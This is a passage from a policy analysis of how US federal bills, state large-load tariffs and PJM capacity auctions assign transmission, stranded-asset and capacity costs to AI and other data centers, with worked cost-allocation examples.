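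Congress passed an amended version of H.R. 2347 that makes eligible "computational-load" customers responsible for all transmission costs assigned to them, according to EconoTimes' *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote* (2026). The term covers facilities used for AI training and deployment, software services and cryptocurrency mining.

That description would fit either incremental or combined pricing, but the combined charge probably survived. After the Senate vote, Heinrich's office still cited an estimate from the consulting firm Grid Strategies that data centers would contribute about $55 billion toward transmission over the next decade, roughly $35 billion more than under current policy (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) explained in *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* that utilities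 would charge data centers more for transmission and use the extra money to reduce what other customers pay. Heinrich's office would have had little reason to keep using the figure if the Senate had removed that mechanism.

The estimate implies that data centers would pay about $20 billion under current policy and 2.75 times as much under BAAJA. In the 500 MW example, combined pricing multiplies the data center's charge by about 2.65 when the lines cost $90 million, but by only 1.4 when they cost $20 million. If current policy amounts to average pricing, Goggin and colleagues are in effect predicting that data centers will need expensive lines. If the lines turn out to be cheap, BAAJA will raise less than $35 billion, though households will also have less cost to avoid. Even $35 billion is modest, since spread evenly over ten years it is $3.5 billion a year, less than 1% of what Americans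 spend on electricity.

The charges for generation, storage and distribution are much weaker than the October coverage suggested. Kircher and Cha (2026), in *BAAJA, data centers, and (un)affordability*, examined the bill's ratepayer section, Section 2107, a week before the Senate vote. They found that its first part gave FERC clear procedures and deadlines only for transmission, which they put at 15% of retail bills. For the other 85%, the section mostly listed voluntary steps for states. Kircher and Cha opposed the bill, but Goggin and colleagues, who described it more favorably, also wrote that states "could" adopt its "Ratepayer Protection Floor." So the federal requirement was probably always narrower than Harder's summary implied.

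Some supporters have nevertheless described the law as if it covered every cost. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that developers of new data centers now have to supply their own power and keep prices from rising in the surrounding community, according to ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026). A transmission charge can't guarantee that prices won't rise. In the earlier example, a $2 per megawatt-hour rise in the market price of power cost other customers about $96 million a year, and combined transmission pricing would return half of that to them.

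Two other October provisions survived at least in part. States can use revenue from data centers to reduce rates for existing customers, and utilities must report their sales to data centers separately, according to a fact sheet from Heinrich that Edwards cites. The reporting rule may matter more than it seems to, since researchers disagree about cost shifts partly because ordinary utility accounts mix data centers with other large customers.

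It is less clear whether the 20 MW minimum survived. Edwards wrote after the Senate vote that the bill applied to "large" data centers, which suggests some minimum remained. But EconoTimes defined the covered customers by what they do and gave no size.

The law's effect also depends on whether it covers data centers that are already running. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island, one of the four sponsors, said in the statement quoted by ABC News that it would make "current and future data centers" pay for the upgrades they require. For a new data center, the incremental cost is the cost of lines not yet built. For one that opened in 2018, FERC would have to decide whether to identify and include lines that customers have been paying for since then, or to count only future upgrades.

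### The exemption for communications facilities

On the day Trump signed BAAJA, the Senate passed a follow-up bill, S. 5848, that would exempt some data centers from the charge. The House has not yet voted on it. *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Ari Natter of Bloomberg, who described the exempt facilities as those that mainly provide internet or cable access, telecommunications or other communications services. An obvious example would be a telephone company's switching center, which is not the kind of facility that angered voters.

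The wording may cover far more than that. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposed BAAJA, pointed out that the exclusion extends to facilities used primarily for "information services." It said this could include all cloud services and companies that run AI models for customers, such as the providers of ChatGPT and Claude, but called the effect uncertain.

Earthjustice's reading is plausible. In US communications law, an information service is roughly a service that lets people store, process or retrieve information over a telecommunications link, and a chatbot fits that definition quite well. But the enacted text expressly covers AI deployment and software services, and a court might hesitate to read an exemption so broadly that it removed most of the customers the law names. A data center that only trains AI models would have a weaker claim to the exemption than one that answers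 users' questions. Many facilities do both, and whether their owners paid about $52 million or $138 million would depend on how "primarily" was interpreted.

### The GRID Savings Act and the House bills

Heinrich's GRID Savings Act is more procedural. The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *GRID Savings Act* summary says that FERC would have to write clear rules on which upgrades a very large new customer needs, what the customer will pay for and how to calculate the amount. The summary lets FERC choose among average, incremental and combined pricing. The bill's 150 MW threshold would also exclude many data centers that the October version of BAAJA covered.

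BAAJA, which Heinrich co-wrote, has since addressed many of the same issues more forcefully. His committee staff's September fact sheet, *Heinrich Outlines How Bipartisan American Affordability & Jobs Act Will Deliver Cheaper Energy*, contrasted BAAJA's requirement to pay all associated transmission costs with "a voluntary structure." If Heinrich reintroduces the GRID Savings Act in 2027, its main contribution on cost may be a standard way to calculate the incremental cost on which BAAJA's charge depends.

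The Make Data Centers Pay Act, from Representative Eugene Vindman of Virginia, would make medium-sized and large data centers cover the full incremental cost of their electric service (Edwards 2026, *New data center bill would shield households from higher electricity, water bills*). That is broader than BAAJA's charge, which covers only transmission, but it may require data centers to pay less for transmission itself. In the $90 million case, a data center that paid that amount would have covered its incremental cost and would owe nothing for the existing network under such a rule.

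Vindman's requirement that data centers cover their incremental cost doesn't stop a state commission from charging them more. If the lines cost $20 million and the commission kept its average price, the data center would pay $48.6 million, well above the required minimum. The requirement would then work like higher-of pricing.

Representative Debbie Dingell of Michigan introduced a different kind of bill in the first week of December. Her Federal Data Center Bill of Rights Act, which Edwards also describes, would require developers to get a permit that depends partly on covering their project's generation, transmission and distribution costs. A new office in the Department of Energy would issue the permits, and existing data centers covered by the bill would need one from 2028. The advantage of a permit is that the government can withhold it, but officials would have to estimate the costs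 before the data center had used any power, and the estimate could be badly wrong by the data center's tenth year.

| Proposal | Data centers covered | Costs they would pay | Enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BAAJA (enacted) | AI, software and cryptocurrency facilities; the minimum was 20 MW in October | All transmission costs assigned to them; other costs if a state chooses | FERC for transmission, states for the rest |
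| GRID Savings Act | 150 MW or more | Grid upgrades, under rules still to be written | FERC |
| Make Data Centers Pay Act | Medium-sized and large | The full incremental cost of electric service | Likely to need state commissions, which approve retail prices |
| Federal Data Center Bill of Rights Act | New and existing covered facilities | Generation, transmission, distribution and environmental costs | Department of Energy permits |

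### A line that serves a data center and a town

All these proposals assume that someone can identify which costs a data center caused. That is simple for a line that serves only the data center, but most high-cost transmission serves many customers.

Suppose a data center and a nearby town both need more capacity. A line for the data center alone would cost $9 million a year, and a line for the town alone would cost $6 million. One larger line can serve both for $12 million. If the utility was going to build the town's line anyway, the data center adds $6 million to the cost. If the utility was going to build the data center's line anyway, the town adds $3 million, and the other $9 million is attributed to the data center.

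Under a test the economist Gerald Faulhaber developed in 1975, neither side subsidizes the other if each pays at least the cost it adds and no more than it would pay for a line of its own. Here the data center could pay anything from $6 million to $9 million and pass the test. Choosing an amount within that range is a matter of judgment, and a law that requires data centers to pay the "full cost" doesn't specify which amount.

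Timing makes the cost harder to divide. If the town wouldn't have needed a line for another ten years, it gets little benefit from having one now, so its fair share would start low and grow. The utility's forecast would largely determine that share, and Kircher and Cha note that utilities have a strong profit motive to keep grid expansion in their own rate bases. Describing a line as a general reliability project rather than a data center's connection can help a utility do that.

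In a complaint at FERC, Maryland's consumer advocate argues that PJM makes ratepayers pay for transmission projects that are driven by data centers and don't benefit those ratepayers, according to *Maryland lawmakers back data center transmission cost complaint at FERC* (Howland, 2026). PJM spreads half the cost of its largest new lines across the whole region in proportion to peak demand, on the theory that a stronger network helps everyone. This is often true, since a big line can prevent blackouts hundreds of miles away. But households can also end up paying for a line that is needed only because of data centers in another state.

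BAAJA makes data centers pay all the transmission costs assigned to them, so how well it protects households depends largely on how FERC assigns those costs. If FERC assigned most of a shared line's cost to households, they could end up covering part of the cost of serving a data center even if the data center paid its full assigned share.

### Several data centers at once

Incremental cost also depends on the order in which customers connect. For example, three companies might each want to connect a 200 MW data center in an area where the network has 300 MW to spare. The network can serve the first, but to serve the second, the utility must build a line that costs $60 million a year. The new line has enough room for the third as well. If the utility charges each company only for the cost added when it connects, the second pays $60 million a year and the other two pay nothing for the line,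 although all three data centers are identical.

The alternative is to study the three together and charge each $20 million. FERC made a similar change for power plants in 2023, when it told grid operators to study new plants in groups instead of one at a time. Group studies seem fairer here, and they give companies less reason to file early requests for projects they may never build. Both methods protect households equally well, as long as the data centers pay the full $60 million. Households lose out if the utility decides that no single data center caused the need for the line and adds it to general network costs. They may also lose out if a company withdraws after construction starts, which BAAJA tries to prevent with separate rules on early exits.

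New power plants raise the same problem on a larger scale. In an October filing at FERC about PJM, the Department of Energy said that continuously tracking whether each project enters service or is "delayed, reduced, or cancelled" could help assign the cost of new generation to the customers responsible for it (Howland, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*, 2026). Without that record, a grid operator can't easily tell which of fifty planned data centers a plant was built for, especially if only thirty open.

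The order of arrival also matters over longer periods. A line that one data center pays for in 2028 will be part of the existing network when another arrives in 2035. Under combined pricing, the second data center would owe a share of the line's cost. The utility would then collect more than the full cost unless it reduced the first data center's charge.

### Projects just below the threshold

A size threshold gives developers a reason to stay under it. Suppose a law applied combined pricing to data centers of 150 MW or more and left smaller ones on average pricing. On the example network, with lines at the same cost per megawatt, a 150 MW data center would pay about $42 million a year under combined pricing and $15 million under average pricing. Going from 149 MW to 150 MW would add nearly $27 million a year to the owner's costs.

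A developer could also avoid a threshold by dividing a large project. A 500 MW project split into four 125 MW sites would escape a 150 MW threshold. To keep each site under 20 MW, the developer would need at least 26 sites, which is hardly practical for a company that wants its computers close together. A low threshold is therefore harder to avoid, but it covers more ordinary businesses and requires regulators to do many more cost studies.

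Congress can also write the definition to combine the demand of separate facilities. A July amendment to H.R. 9340 in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) counts a customer's facilities "in the aggregate" and covers those with a peak demand of at least 100 MW "at a single site or campus." Five 25 MW buildings on one campus would count as 125 MW, but two 75 MW sites a few miles apart would not be combined, even if they used the same substation and required the same new line.

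The amendment also defines the customer as one electricity consumer with one or more facilities. A developer that put each building on a campus into a separate company, with its own electricity contract, could argue that no single consumer reached 100 MW. Lawmakers could prevent this by counting companies with common ownership as one consumer, but many data centers rent space to unrelated tenants, and a tenant with its own contract might really be a separate customer.

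Small data centers can add to transmission costs even if they connect only to local distribution wires, and one bill before the U.S. Congress includes a finding to that effect. Ten 19 MW data centers in one county would add 190 MW to the utility's peak, and the regional grid would have to deliver as much power to them as to a single 190 MW data center. It would therefore make more sense to base the charge on the total new demand that a part of the network has to serve, and use project size only to decide which projects are worth billing separately.

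## Who pays if a data center leaves early or is never built

Even a charge that exactly matches a data center's incremental cost protects other customers only while the data center keeps paying. Utilities recover the cost of lines and power plants over decades, but a technology company's plans can change in a few years. If a data center closes in its sixth year, most of the cost of the equipment the utility built for it is still unpaid, and other customers can be left with a large bill. This unpaid amount is called a stranded cost, as is the cost of equipment built for a data center that never opens.

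*Protecting Ratepayers from Data Centers Is, Well, Complicated* (2026), a post by the economist Severin Borenstein on the Energy Institute Blog, treats early exit as a separate problem from paying for new grid investment. Borenstein says a data center may not last because of bankruptcy, a change of strategy or a better location. A data center can also open late or be smaller than planned, and Americans for a Clean Energy Grid (2026), a coalition that promotes new transmission, counts both as risks to existing customers.

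A state can make a utility's shareholders absorb a stranded cost. In 1989 the Supreme Court upheld a Pennsylvania law that stopped utilities from charging customers for canceled nuclear plants. But regulators often let a utility recover spending that was prudent when it was made, partly because lenders would otherwise demand higher interest. Since 2006, FERC has let transmission owners apply to recover the full prudent cost of a project abandoned for reasons beyond their control, and a data center's cancellation would probably qualify. Other customers will therefore probably pay most of the cost unless the data center's owner has agreed to pay it.

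### Requests for power that may never be used

Developers have usually paid little to request power from a utility. A developer may file a request before it has a tenant or financing, hoping that a site with power will attract both. A company that wants one data center may also file in several places and build wherever it can connect first. If it asks four utilities for 300 MW each, their combined forecasts include 1,200 MW of demand, 900 MW of which will never exist. Each utility sees only the request it received, so it can't easily spot the duplicates.

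AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, had requests from 50 customers for a total of 30,000 MW in the summer of 2025, according to E&E News' *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*. Its existing customers' peak demand has been between 8,000 and 10,500 MW in recent years, so building for every request would have meant roughly quadrupling the system. After the utility began requiring financial commitments, developers signed contracts for about 5,600 MW.

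Data centers' requests for power can cost households money even if the utility never builds anything to serve them. PJM buys capacity ahead of time to meet a forecast of peak demand, so a forecast that includes many unlikely projects can raise the capacity price now. The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026) reported that the Ohio Manufacturers' Association has argued this is already happening. The association represents large power users who want lower prices, but the mechanism it describes is real. An exit fee wouldn't undo the added cost, because the extra money would already have gone to power plant owners across the region.

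### What each protection covers

Suppose the utility serving the 500 MW data center with expensive lines recovers $90 million a year for 30 years, or $2.7 billion in total. The data center signs a 12-year contract and promises to pay at least 80% of the annual charge whether or not it uses the power, but it leaves after year 5.

By then it has paid $450 million, and $2,250 million is still due. Minimum payments of $72 million a year for the remaining seven years of the contract total $504 million. Other customers pay the remaining $1,746 million unless somebody else uses the lines.

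The increase for other customers is easy to overlook because most of it comes late. In years 6 to 12, they pay an extra $18 million a year, or 1.8% of the cost of the $1 billion network. From year 13, they pay an extra $90 million a year for 18 years.

These totals count a dollar in year 30 the same as a dollar today. At a 7% discount rate, the cost remaining when the data center leaves is worth about $1,049 million, and the minimum payments are worth $388 million. The contract then covers 37% of the remaining cost instead of 22%, leaving other customers to cover $661 million.

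Combined pricing wouldn't make up for the $1,746 million loss either. It would have saved other customers $47.6 million a year while the data center was running, or $238 million over five years, less than a seventh of the loss.

A minimum payment mainly protects against a data center that uses less power than it asked for. If the site runs as planned, the minimum costs the owner almost nothing, because utilities usually base it on peak demand, and a busy data center's peak is close to what it reserved. The owner does lose the chance to save money by scaling back the site. Raising the minimum in the example from 80% to 100% would bring in only another $126 million, because the contract would still end in year 12.

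Contract length matters far more, because the 18 years after the contract ends account for $1,620 million of the $1,746 million. But a longer contract is harder for a data center's owner to accept. Owners replace their computers several times in 30 years, and a developer that rents out its building may not have a tenant committed for even half that time.

An exit fee lets the customer end the contract early by paying a set amount. It fully protects other customers only if it at least equals the payments the departing customer would otherwise have owed. In the example, a fee of three years' minimum payments would be $216 million, so the customer would save $288 million by paying the fee instead. But the utility would get its money sooner and could offer the capacity to someone else.

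A bankrupt customer may not keep these promises. Developers often put each data center in its own company, and if that company fails, the utility has to compete with other creditors for whatever the site is worth. Utilities therefore ask for collateral, such as cash or a bank's letter of credit, or for a guarantee from the parent company.

Collateral worth half of all the minimum payments in the 12-year contract would be $432 million. If the utility held that amount when the company failed after year 5, it would recover most of the $504 million it was owed. A letter of credit for $432 million would cost the company about $6.5 million a year if the bank charged 1.5%. A parent guarantee requires less cash, but it may limit how much the parent can borrow, and it protects the utility only if the parent is able to pay. Neither one reduces the $1,746 million, because the company never promised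 to pay that part.

Making a data center pay for its lines before construction can remove the stranded cost. If $90 million a year for 30 years gives the utility a 7% return, the lines cost about $1.1 billion to build. If the data center paid that at the start and later left, other customers would owe at most the upkeep. That is a lot of money to tie up, but it's only about a tenth of what a 500 MW AI data center costs. An investor-owned utility may be less keen, because it earns no return on equipment that a customer has paid for. Under a cheaper version, the customer pays for construction only if it cancels.

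Finally, another customer might use the lines. If a new data center took them over in year 13 and paid the full $90 million a year, the stranded cost would fall to $126 million. Finding a replacement is plausible where demand is growing, but less so for a line to a remote site. It also depends on why the first data center left. If one company fails, its rivals may want its grid connection, but if demand for AI computing drops, many data centers could close together and few companies would want the connections.

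### Terms in Ohio and Virginia

More utilities are putting these protections into large-load tariffs. *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules* (Martucci, 2026) reported Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory research showing that the number of active and proposed tariffs had risen sharply since early 2025. The average minimum size for coverage had also risen, so a mid-sized data center may still get ordinary terms.

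Ohio's utility regulator, PUCO, adopted AEP Ohio's tariff on 9 July 2025 as part of a settlement with the utility, the state's consumer advocate and others (PUCO, 2025). Virginia's regulator approved a new rate class, GS-5, for Dominion Energy's largest customers in November 2025 (WYDaily, 2025). The class targets steady users of power, whose average use is roughly 75% or more of their peak, according to Citizen Portal, a site that summarizes public meetings.

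| Term | AEP Ohio | Dominion's GS-5 class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In effect from | 23 July 2025 | 1 January 2027 |
| Customers covered | New data centers and expansions of 25 MW or more | Customers of about 25 MW or more, in any industry, with average use of roughly 75% of their peak or higher |
| Contract length | Up to 4 years of ramp-up, plus 8 years | 14 years, including up to 4 years of ramp-up |
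| Minimum payment | Up to 85% of contracted capacity | 85% of contracted transmission and distribution demand, 60% of generation demand |
| Early exit | 36 months of minimum charges, and only after the fifth year following ramp-up | An early-termination fee |

The Ohio terms, from AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* page, set a minimum below 85% for smaller sites. A data center just over 25 MW has to pay for about 15 MW, or 60%, and the share rises with size until it reaches 85% at about 117 MW. A second minimum is 85% of the customer's highest monthly demand in the past 11 months, and the customer pays whichever minimum is larger.

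The ramp-up period lowers the guaranteed amount further. A new data center can start at 50% of its final contracted capacity and move to 65%, 80% and 90% over the next three years. If the minimum payment follows those steps, a 12-year contract for a large site guarantees about 9.2 years' worth of full charges. At $90 million a year, the contract would guarantee $830 million of the $2,700 million.

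A customer that uses AEP Ohio's exit fee to leave its contract early pays at least as much as it would have owed by staying. The fee equals three years of minimum charges, and the customer can't use it until three years or less remain on the contract.

Under the tariff, a departing customer can also ask AEP Ohio to assign up to 25% of its contracted capacity to another data center instead of paying the exit fee on that part. The new customer has to meet the same collateral rules and pay for any equipment needed for the transfer. The two companies can't pay each other for the capacity itself, which presumably discourages developers from reserving power to resell it.

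Customers must provide a guarantee or collateral equal to half of their total minimum charges, unless they have both a strong credit rating and cash worth more than ten times the required collateral. In the $830 million case, the collateral would be $415 million and the exemption would require more than $4.15 billion in cash. The largest technology companies could meet that test, so the requirement applies mostly to smaller developers. That seems sensible, since they are also more likely to go bankrupt.

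Under the strictest rule, a customer that cancels, or delays by more than 12 months, must reimburse all of AEP Ohio's buildout costs. This obligation ends once the project is complete. Ohio households are therefore much better protected against a data center that is never finished than against one that runs for nine years and closes.

Virginia's contracts run for 14 years. They apply to customers who both sign and first take service on or after 1 January 2027, according to the order as quoted by the Thomas Jefferson Institute, a Virginia think tank. The generation minimum matters because Dominion, unlike AEP Ohio, owns power plants to serve its customers. A lower minimum leaves more of a plant's cost at risk if a data center shrinks. Dominion may be able to sell the spare power in PJM's market, but a line to a closed data center has no similar use.

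Virginia also requires some customers to post collateral. A commission representative told legislators that the collateral could be up to 60% of the minimum charges over the contract, according to Citizen Portal. The Piedmont Environmental Council, a Virginia conservation group, said the contracts included early-termination fees, but it had wanted 20-year contracts.

The table below applies different terms to the data center that leaves after year 5. It ignores ramp-up and assumes the data center owes the minimum payment until the contract ends.

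| Contract | Data center pays after leaving | Other customers pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No minimum payment | $0 | $2,250 million |
| 12 years, 80% minimum | $504 million | $1,746 million |
| 12 years, 85% minimum (the longest AEP Ohio contract) | $536 million | $1,715 million |
| 14 years, 85% minimum (Virginia, for lines) | $689 million | $1,562 million |
| 20 years, 85% minimum | $1,148 million | $1,103 million |

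The table probably makes the two tariffs look better than they are, because it assumes that the data center's annual charge covers the full $90 million. Under average pricing, the charge would be about $52 million, and an 85% minimum would be about $44 million. A contract can only guarantee a share of the price the utility charges, so if that price is low, even a strict minimum may leave other customers paying a good part of the cost.

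### How many requests survived Ohio's terms

Virginia has no results yet. In Ohio, AEP Ohio reported the numbers to its regulator in a letter of 12 February 2026, which New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks* describes:

| Stage | Data-center demand |
| --- | --- |
| Requests before the tariff | More than 30,000 MW |
| Developers requested a formal study | 13,023 MW at 36 sites |
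| Developers signed contracts | 5,642 MW |

The first drop, of more than half the requested demand, suggests that many of the requests were not serious. To get a study, a developer only had to own, lease or have an option on the land and pay a fee of $10,000 to $100,000, which is almost nothing for a company planning to spend billions.

The second drop, of 57%, is better evidence about the effect of the financial terms, because these developers had paid for a study and then saw what the contract would cost them. But some may have missed the 60-day deadline to sign, which AEP Ohio would treat as a withdrawal, according to the law firm Vorys. Others may have moved to a utility with easier terms. In that case, the project was real, and the tariff moved its risk to another utility's customers.

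The Ohio Manufacturers' Association rejects the comparison with 30,000 MW. Its president said that the figure was a "speculative claim to the media" which AEP Ohio never used for planning, and that the utility had not reduced the forecast it gives PJM. The association has also challenged the tariff in the Ohio Supreme Court. If its president is right about the forecast, the tariff has shortened AEP Ohio's list of requests but has done less to hold down the capacity price than the drop in requests suggests. The fall from 13,023 MW to 5,642 MW doesn't depend on the disputed figure.

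A bigger limitation is that the tariff exempts data centers that signed contracts before it. The Marietta Times reports that they account for 12,219 MW. That is about 68% of AEP Ohio's contracted data-center demand. AEP Ohio notes that this exemption could change in its pending rate case.

Nobody has tested Ohio's exit rules either. The contract period starts when the data center gets power, and a customer must wait at least five more years before it can pay the exit fee and leave, so none can do so before the 2030s. Results so far show that the terms discourage requests, but it will be years before anyone knows whether they would recover enough money from a data center that failed.

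### What BAAJA adds

BAAJA, as introduced, went further than either state. In October, Harder reported that data centers would still owe infrastructure costs if they stopped buying electricity before the utility had recovered them. Utilities would also have to obtain financial guarantees before building anything to serve a data center. The Senate later amended the bill, and it isn't clear that both provisions became law in that form.

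In the example, continuing liability would replace the 12-year limit. The data center would owe the whole $2,250 million after leaving, so in theory other customers would owe nothing, even without a 30-year contract. If another customer later used the lines, regulators would need to reduce the data center's debt, or the utility would collect the same cost twice.

How much of this households would receive depends on the guarantee. If the data center belongs to a company with no other assets and that company goes bankrupt, its $2.25 billion liability is worth little. A guarantee of about $1.1 billion, the cost of building the lines, would cover the loss. One based on Ohio's formula would provide $432 million. Harder's account doesn't give a required amount, and a law that let regulators or utilities set it could lead to either result.

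The liability may also cover only part of the equipment. The law firm Orrick's *The President Signs Law to Speed Transmission Development, Shift Data Center Costs* (2026) describes the signed act as protecting ratepayers from the costs of providing transmission service to data centers. This fits Kircher and Cha's reading of the bill's firm federal rules.

Suppose that $50 million of the $90 million a year is for transmission and $40 million is for local distribution equipment. Federal liability would cover all $1,250 million of the unpaid transmission cost. Only the state's tariff would protect households from the other $1,000 million, and a 12-year contract with an 80% minimum would recover $224 million of that. Other customers would still pay $776 million, less than half of the original gap. A new power plant would leave a larger gap, because plants can cost more than lines and the transmission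 charge doesn't cover generation.

State tariffs and individual contracts still determine who pays for most stranded costs other than transmission. The October version's guarantees had to be in place before construction, so they would not cover equipment that utilities have already built. If a data center signed early, as most in AEP Ohio's territory did, its original contract may be the only protection other customers have.

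## Requiring data centers to bring their own power

In regions that buy capacity at auction, a data center that pays for every power line it needs can still raise the capacity price for every other buyer.

Suppose data-center growth raises the capacity price, which is the price of keeping one megawatt available for one day, from $100 to $150. Other customers, who together need 50,000 MW, then pay 50,000 × $50 × 365, or about $913 million more a year, even though nobody built a power line for the data centers. If the data centers need 5,000 MW, they pay about $274 million a year for their own capacity.

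In theory, the high price attracts new plants, which bring it back down. Requiring data centers to bring their own power is meant to prevent the price increase by adding supply at the same time as demand.

### PJM's auction results

PJM forecasts peak demand for a year that starts in June, adds a reserve, and accepts the cheapest offers from power suppliers until it has enough. The last offer it accepts generally sets the price for everyone. It normally buys three years ahead, though the latest auction came about 23 months before the year it covers. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives these results:

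| Year of supply | Price per megawatt-day | Total value | Shortfall against PJM's target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | none |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | none |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 (at the cap) | $16.1 billion | none |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 (at the cap) | $16.4 billion | about 6,500 MW |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 (at the cap) | $16.4 billion | 6,831 MW |

If its supplier passed on the full price, a household that draws 3 kilowatts at the regional peak would have paid about $32 for capacity in 2024/25 and $296 in 2025/26, an increase of $22 a month. Average electricity bills in New Jersey rose by roughly 17% to 20% in 2025, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the state's utility regulator. Data centers were one cause of the jump in capacity prices. Another was that PJM began crediting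 many power plants with less capacity in the 2025/26 auction, which made supply look tighter.

A deal with the region's governors set both the caps and a minimum price. PJM estimates that without the caps, the latest price would have been $554.72 in most of the region and $776.69 in northern Illinois, and the total would have been $13.3 billion higher. The extra money would have bought only 77 MW more supply. PJM's simulation reused suppliers' actual offers, so it can't show whether years of higher prices would have attracted more plants.

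High prices have attracted few new power plants so far. The latest auction brought in only 525 MW from new plants and upgrades to existing ones. Lahvis and colleagues blame slow permitting, equipment shortages and the auction's one-year price guarantee, which is short for an investor whose plant will run for decades. If new plants can't be built quickly, high prices mostly benefit the owners of existing ones. The cap will also apply to the next auction, which PJM (2026) scheduled for December.

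### How much of the price is due to data centers

Joseph Bowring, who heads PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, attributes $6.3 billion (38%) of the latest capacity auction's $16.4 billion cost to data centers. Over the last four auctions, the figure is $29.4 billion (46%) of $63.6 billion, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026).

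The monitor makes such estimates by rerunning the auction without data centers in the demand forecast and comparing the result with the actual one. The $6.3 billion comes to about $94 for each of the 67 million people PJM serves, though data centers and other businesses pay a share of it. Customers whose suppliers own power plants or have long-term contracts are also partly protected from the auction price.

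The monitor's method removes existing data centers as well as planned ones, so it doesn't estimate how much the bill would fall if data centers stopped growing now. It would also attribute a large cost to any other large source of demand. Rerunning the auction without air conditioning, for example, would attribute billions of dollars to air conditioning, and the shares for all sources could add up to well over 100%.

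Still, data centers are a reasonable group to single out because they are the main reason demand is growing, whereas air conditioning was already part of demand when capacity cost $29. Lahvis and colleagues cite a PJM forecast that the summer peak will rise from 156,000 MW in 2026 to 183,000 MW in 2030, largely because of data centers.

Some of the forecast demand may never appear. PJM executives had warned that utilities' forecasts were inflated, and PJM cut its own outlook in January, according to Energy Connects' *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom*. Utilities have since lowered their forecasts again. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies, cited in Howland (2026), *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*, think PJM may now need to buy only 630 MW to fill the gap, instead of about 6,800 MW. PJM would still have been short in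 July with the lower forecast, so the price might well have reached the cap anyway, but customers shouldn't have to rely on a cap to protect them from the cost of demand that doesn't exist.

In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the AI industry, put most of the blame on PJM. They rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy and estimate that errors in it cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. This conflicts with the monitor's estimate less than it seems to. When supply is tight, a few thousand megawatts can change the price a lot, so fixing the model and removing data centers could each have saved billions, with some overlap between the two savings.

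Different rules might not have lowered prices. PJM (2024) argued that rules the monitor had recommended would have raised the 2025/26 price to the maximum across the whole region.

The 38% figure is therefore a decent estimate of how much less PJM's customers would pay if the auction included no data centers, given the plants that exist now. But no proposal would remove the data centers already running, so the figure is a poor estimate of what a new law would save. If new data centers had to bring new supply, the monitor expects that uncertain forecasts of their demand would have little or no effect on other customers, but the effect of existing data centers would remain, according to the American Public Power Association.

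Capacity is also only part of what utilities buy. Wholesale power in PJM cost $67 billion in 2025, up from $43.5 billion in 2024, Utility Dive reported, citing the monitor's annual review. Capacity costs rose fastest, from 6.5% of the total to about 16%, but energy, meaning the electricity itself, added roughly $14 billion, compared with $8 billion for capacity. A data center whose own plant ran only at peak times would hold down the capacity price but could still raise the energy price in the other 8,000 or more hours of the year.

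### Four ways to supply a data center

"Bring your own power" can mean several things, and they affect other customers differently. Here is what each would mean for a 500 MW data center:

| Arrangement | Extra capacity the grid needs | Payment toward the existing network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary grid service | Enough for the full 500 MW, plus reserves | Yes |
| Contract for new supply, while connected | None beyond the new supply, if it opens on time | Yes |
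| On-site plant, with the grid as backup | Anywhere from a little to the full amount | Usually less |
| Complete separation from the grid | None | None |
| Grid service, with cuts at peak times | Little or none, if the cuts are reliable | Yes, but possibly less |

Under a contract for new supply, the data center pays someone to build a power plant, battery or other resource elsewhere on the grid. The supply has to be new because if the data center signs a contract with an existing nuclear plant, that plant's power is no longer available to other customers, and the capacity price can rise just as if the data center had signed nothing. The new supply also has to cover the reserve. PJM's target is 20% more installed capacity than peak demand, so a 500 MW data center needs about 600 MW of typical plants.

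Bowring wants large customers in PJM to contract for their own generation. For those that can't, PJM would hold a separate auction and buy power under 15-year contracts. Other customers would then pay a price that didn't reflect the data centers' demand. The separate auction would have to exclude existing plants, or it would draw supply away from the main auction. A 15-year contract also worsens the exit problem, since someone would have to keep paying for the plant if the data center closed in year six.

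PJM has proposed a one-off version, a special purchase called a backstop, to fill the gap left by the July auction. FERC approved only part of the plan in September because of concerns about who would pay, according to Howland's *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* (2026). On 29 October, PJM filed a new version that would assign the cost to the large customers driving the shortage and change the credit and exit rules for their suppliers (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal*, 2026). The purchase would begin on 1 March 2027.

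An on-site plant doesn't eliminate a data center's grid costs if the grid provides backup. If the plant breaks down on the hottest afternoon of the year, the data center needs 500 MW from the grid, so the utility still has to build lines that can carry it. The region needs less than 500 MW of spare generating capacity per site, because ten such sites are unlikely to lose their plants on the same day, though a cold snap that interrupts gas supplies could knock out several at once. If the backup contract requires the data center to shut down whenever the grid is short of power, it needs hardly any reserve. Otherwise, other customers may be paying for its backup.

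### Cutting use at peak times

The fourth approach needs no new power plant. PJM buys capacity to get through a small number of hours, mostly on very hot or very cold days. If a data center can stop drawing grid power in those hours, PJM does not have to buy capacity for it. The data center could pause some of its computing, move work to another region, or switch to batteries or generators.

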